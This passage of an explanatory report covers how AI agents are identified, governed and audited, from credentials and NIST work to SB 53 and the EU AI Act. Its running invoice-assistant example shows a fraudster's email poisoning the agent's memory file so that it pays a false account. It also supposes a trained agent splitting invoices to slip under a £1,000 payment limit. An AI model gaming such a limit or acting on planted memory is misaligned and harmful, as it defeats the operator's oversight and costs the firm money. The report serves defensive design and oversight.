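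IDs pose risks to people who use agents. A company could track one person's assistant across services, as cookies track a browser. Flanagan (2026) raises the same concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, where identifying agents was a recurring theme. Thieves could also steal IDs, and people who run their own models could omit them. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials of IDs, mainly where AI systems make large payments or contact people, and would still let systems without IDs use services.

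### What a credential can verify

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four things that a digital credential might identify:

| Identity | What it picks out | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the trained network | weights that many other customers also use |
| Agent | one configuration of a model | the model with the firm's prompt and tools |
| Workload | one running process | the process that handled Thursday's invoice |
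| Delegated | authority from a person or organisation | the firm's permission to pay suppliers |

All of these could have been genuine on Thursday, and the fraudster would still have received the money. Otsuka and colleagues explain that current methods verify the container of an identity, such as a certificate, but can't guarantee what the agent will do next. They describe a proposal to derive part of the credential from the model's weights, so that any change to the model would invalidate the credential. That would not have helped either, because the fraudster changed the memory file and not the model.

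*AI Identity* also finds a gap in the standards for agents that delegate to other agents. OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another, works well for a single delegation. But as of April 2026, no standard ready for everyday use let each service along a longer chain trace a request back to the person who authorised it, or check that no step had widened the permission. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations even treated agents as separate identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. Others let agents use a person's login. If the invoice assistant used the clerk's login, the bank's records would show that the clerk had requested every payment.

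The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still choosing its approach to agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with its task, and whether it should depend on hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also ask how to connect an agent's identity to that of a human approver. Their planned demonstration project covers agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would include the building firm's assistant but not one that the fraudster ran. According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew over 600 formal responses, and NIST was still planning the demonstration in November.

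*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for model developers to announce material changes to a model, such as further training, so that others can recheck its credentials. Rechecking them would also make sense after a change to the scaffold, since removing the £1,000 limit changed the assistant's payments but not the model.

A bank also needs to know how far to trust an agent it has identified. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore separates an agent's identity from a profile of its reliability. A bank with both could recognise the invoice assistant but still delay its payments to new accounts if the profile showed that it handled changed bank details badly.

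### The units in current rules

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, defines its scope by model. It places duties on the developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm would be very large, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident.

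The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, but most of its duties concern AI systems. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components, such as a user interface. The "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The "deployer" uses a system in its work. If the building firm assembled the assistant for its own use, it could be both the provider and the deployer of the system, while the company that trained the model would be the provider of the model.

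| Rule or proposal | Main unit | Who answers for it | What the unit leaves out in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | frontier model | developer | scaffold, memory file and clerk |
| EU AI Act | AI system, with separate rules for models | provider and deployer | clerk |
| AI IDs | instance | whoever the ID leads to | the memory that connects instances |
| A-corp | everything that acts under one company's key | the company, and its owners up to their stake | clerk, if people approve from outside |

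SB 53 would not cover a £940 fraud, even if the assistant ran on a frontier model. Its choice of unit could also cause problems in the severe cases it was written for. *How to Count AIs* points out that the law does not explain how to attribute an evasion of control when a system includes many instances and sub-agents. If a model evaded control only in one company's scaffold, the developer might find nothing wrong when testing the model alone.

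The AI Act's unit fits the invoice assistant better because it includes the scaffold and the memory file. But paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the strictest duties, including human oversight and record-keeping, would probably not apply. If the assistant wrote to suppliers, the Act's transparency rules might require it to be recognisable as an AI. Otsuka and colleagues add that the Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority.

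Guidance specific to AI agents focuses more on delegation. Otsuka and colleagues describe advice from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency that organisations should keep a registry of trusted agents, give them short-lived credentials and forbid them from passing privileges to each other without explicit authorisation. This advice treats the configured agent as the unit of oversight and the organisation that registers it as responsible for it.

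### Agents from different organisations

An operator can choose a boundary around its own software, but its agents may interact with someone else's agents. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under "singular governance", one organisation controls all the agents, as the building firm controls its main model and its mail reader. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept shared rules. For example, the timber supplier's agent might send invoices through a trading platform that requires registered bank details. The building firm could then rely on the platform's check even though it could not inspect the supplier's agent. In an "open environment", there is no common authority, and an organisation should distrust a stranger's agent until it has verified what it can.

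The firm controls both of the invoice assistant's models, as in singular governance, but the mail reader accepted messages from anyone on the internet, and information from those messages appeared in the memory file as the firm's own. The classification is therefore most useful if the firm applies it to each connection. For example, the firm could trust its mail reader to summarise accurately and still distrust any bank details in the summary.

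In wider deployments, the boundary that best predicts behaviour also differs from the one that anybody can control. If the firm's agent and the supplier's agent learned to time their invoices and payments around each other, an analyst might predict the payments best by treating the pair as one system, but neither company could change the whole system alone. Reid and colleagues add that some outcomes have no single faulty step, because the behaviour comes from the interaction. Such systems were still rare in mid-2026. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but seldom connected them deliberately across business functions.

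### Three designs

How much an outsider can inspect also depends on where the designers put control. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* compares three designs, which the building firm could apply like this:

| Design | How a payment happens | Where the £1,000 limit is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded service | the model recommends, and the clerk pays | the clerk's permissions at the bank | people may follow bad advice |
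| Cartesian agent | the model requests, and the scaffold checks and pays | the scaffold's code | small changes to prompts or formats can alter behaviour |
| Integrated agent | one trained system reads, remembers, decides and pays | habits learned in training | outsiders find it harder to constrain or audit |

With a bounded service, people keep the authority to act, although a model that can't pay anyone can still influence who gets paid. A Cartesian agent can do more by itself, and the operator can inspect its interface. An auditor can read the limit in the code, open the memory file and list the requests that the scaffold blocked. But the interface can seem more informative than it is, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its request.

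An integrated agent might cope better with surprises because it would learn from the results of its own actions. But the auditor could no longer read its rules. To find out whether the agent had a £1,000 limit, the auditor would have to test it with many invoices or study its internal activity, and neither method would guarantee how it would handle the next invoice. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* infers this loss of oversight from the agent's design and does not measure it. Better tools for reading a model's activity could reduce the loss.

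External limits would still help, since the bank could refuse any payment above £1,000 regardless of how the agent worked internally. But if training had rewarded the agent for the number of invoices it cleared, it might learn to split larger invoices into payments below the limit. The more a system learns from results, the more opportunities it has to find ways around such limits.

The paper predicts that control will keep moving into models unless people deliberately resist it, and suggests that leading companies may increasingly sell a model and its scaffold as one product. The boundary between the two would still exist, but the customer could not see it. A firm that bought such a product might have no access to the prompts that led its assistant to make a bad payment unless its contract required the seller to keep and share them.

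### Choices for the operator

The operator should test the assistant as it will run, with the firm's own prompt, memory file and approval screen, because the developer's tests of the model can't cover these. The operator should repeat the tests whenever the prompt, memory file or approval screen changes. A useful test would be to plant a false change of bank details on one day and send the invoice several days later, since testing either day alone could miss the connection.

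Permissions work best close to the action they control. The £1,000 limit restricted the size of payments but not who received them, so the firm also needs a separate permission for changing a supplier's account. Ordinary tool connections may not provide one. Otsuka and colleagues note that under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, an agent logged in to a server can use every tool on it. The firm could move the supplier records to a different server or have the scaffold check each call.

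A log of payments would show only that the money had left. To explain the fraud, the firm would need the prompt behind each request, the source of every entry in the memory file and a copy of what the clerk saw. It should also keep the requests that the scaffold refused, because they can reveal a goal that the limit normally hides. Booth and colleagues list tracking the sources of prompts and data among the aims of NIST's project. Such logs will contain other people's emails, so the firm has to decide who may read the logs and when to delete them.

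When something goes wrong, the firm should first tell whoever can still limit the damage. The bank may be able to freeze the £940. The model's developer can check whether the same trick works on other customers' assistants. The firm should also tell the timber supplier, because the fraudster may have sent the same email to its other customers, whose assistants could already have the false account number on file.
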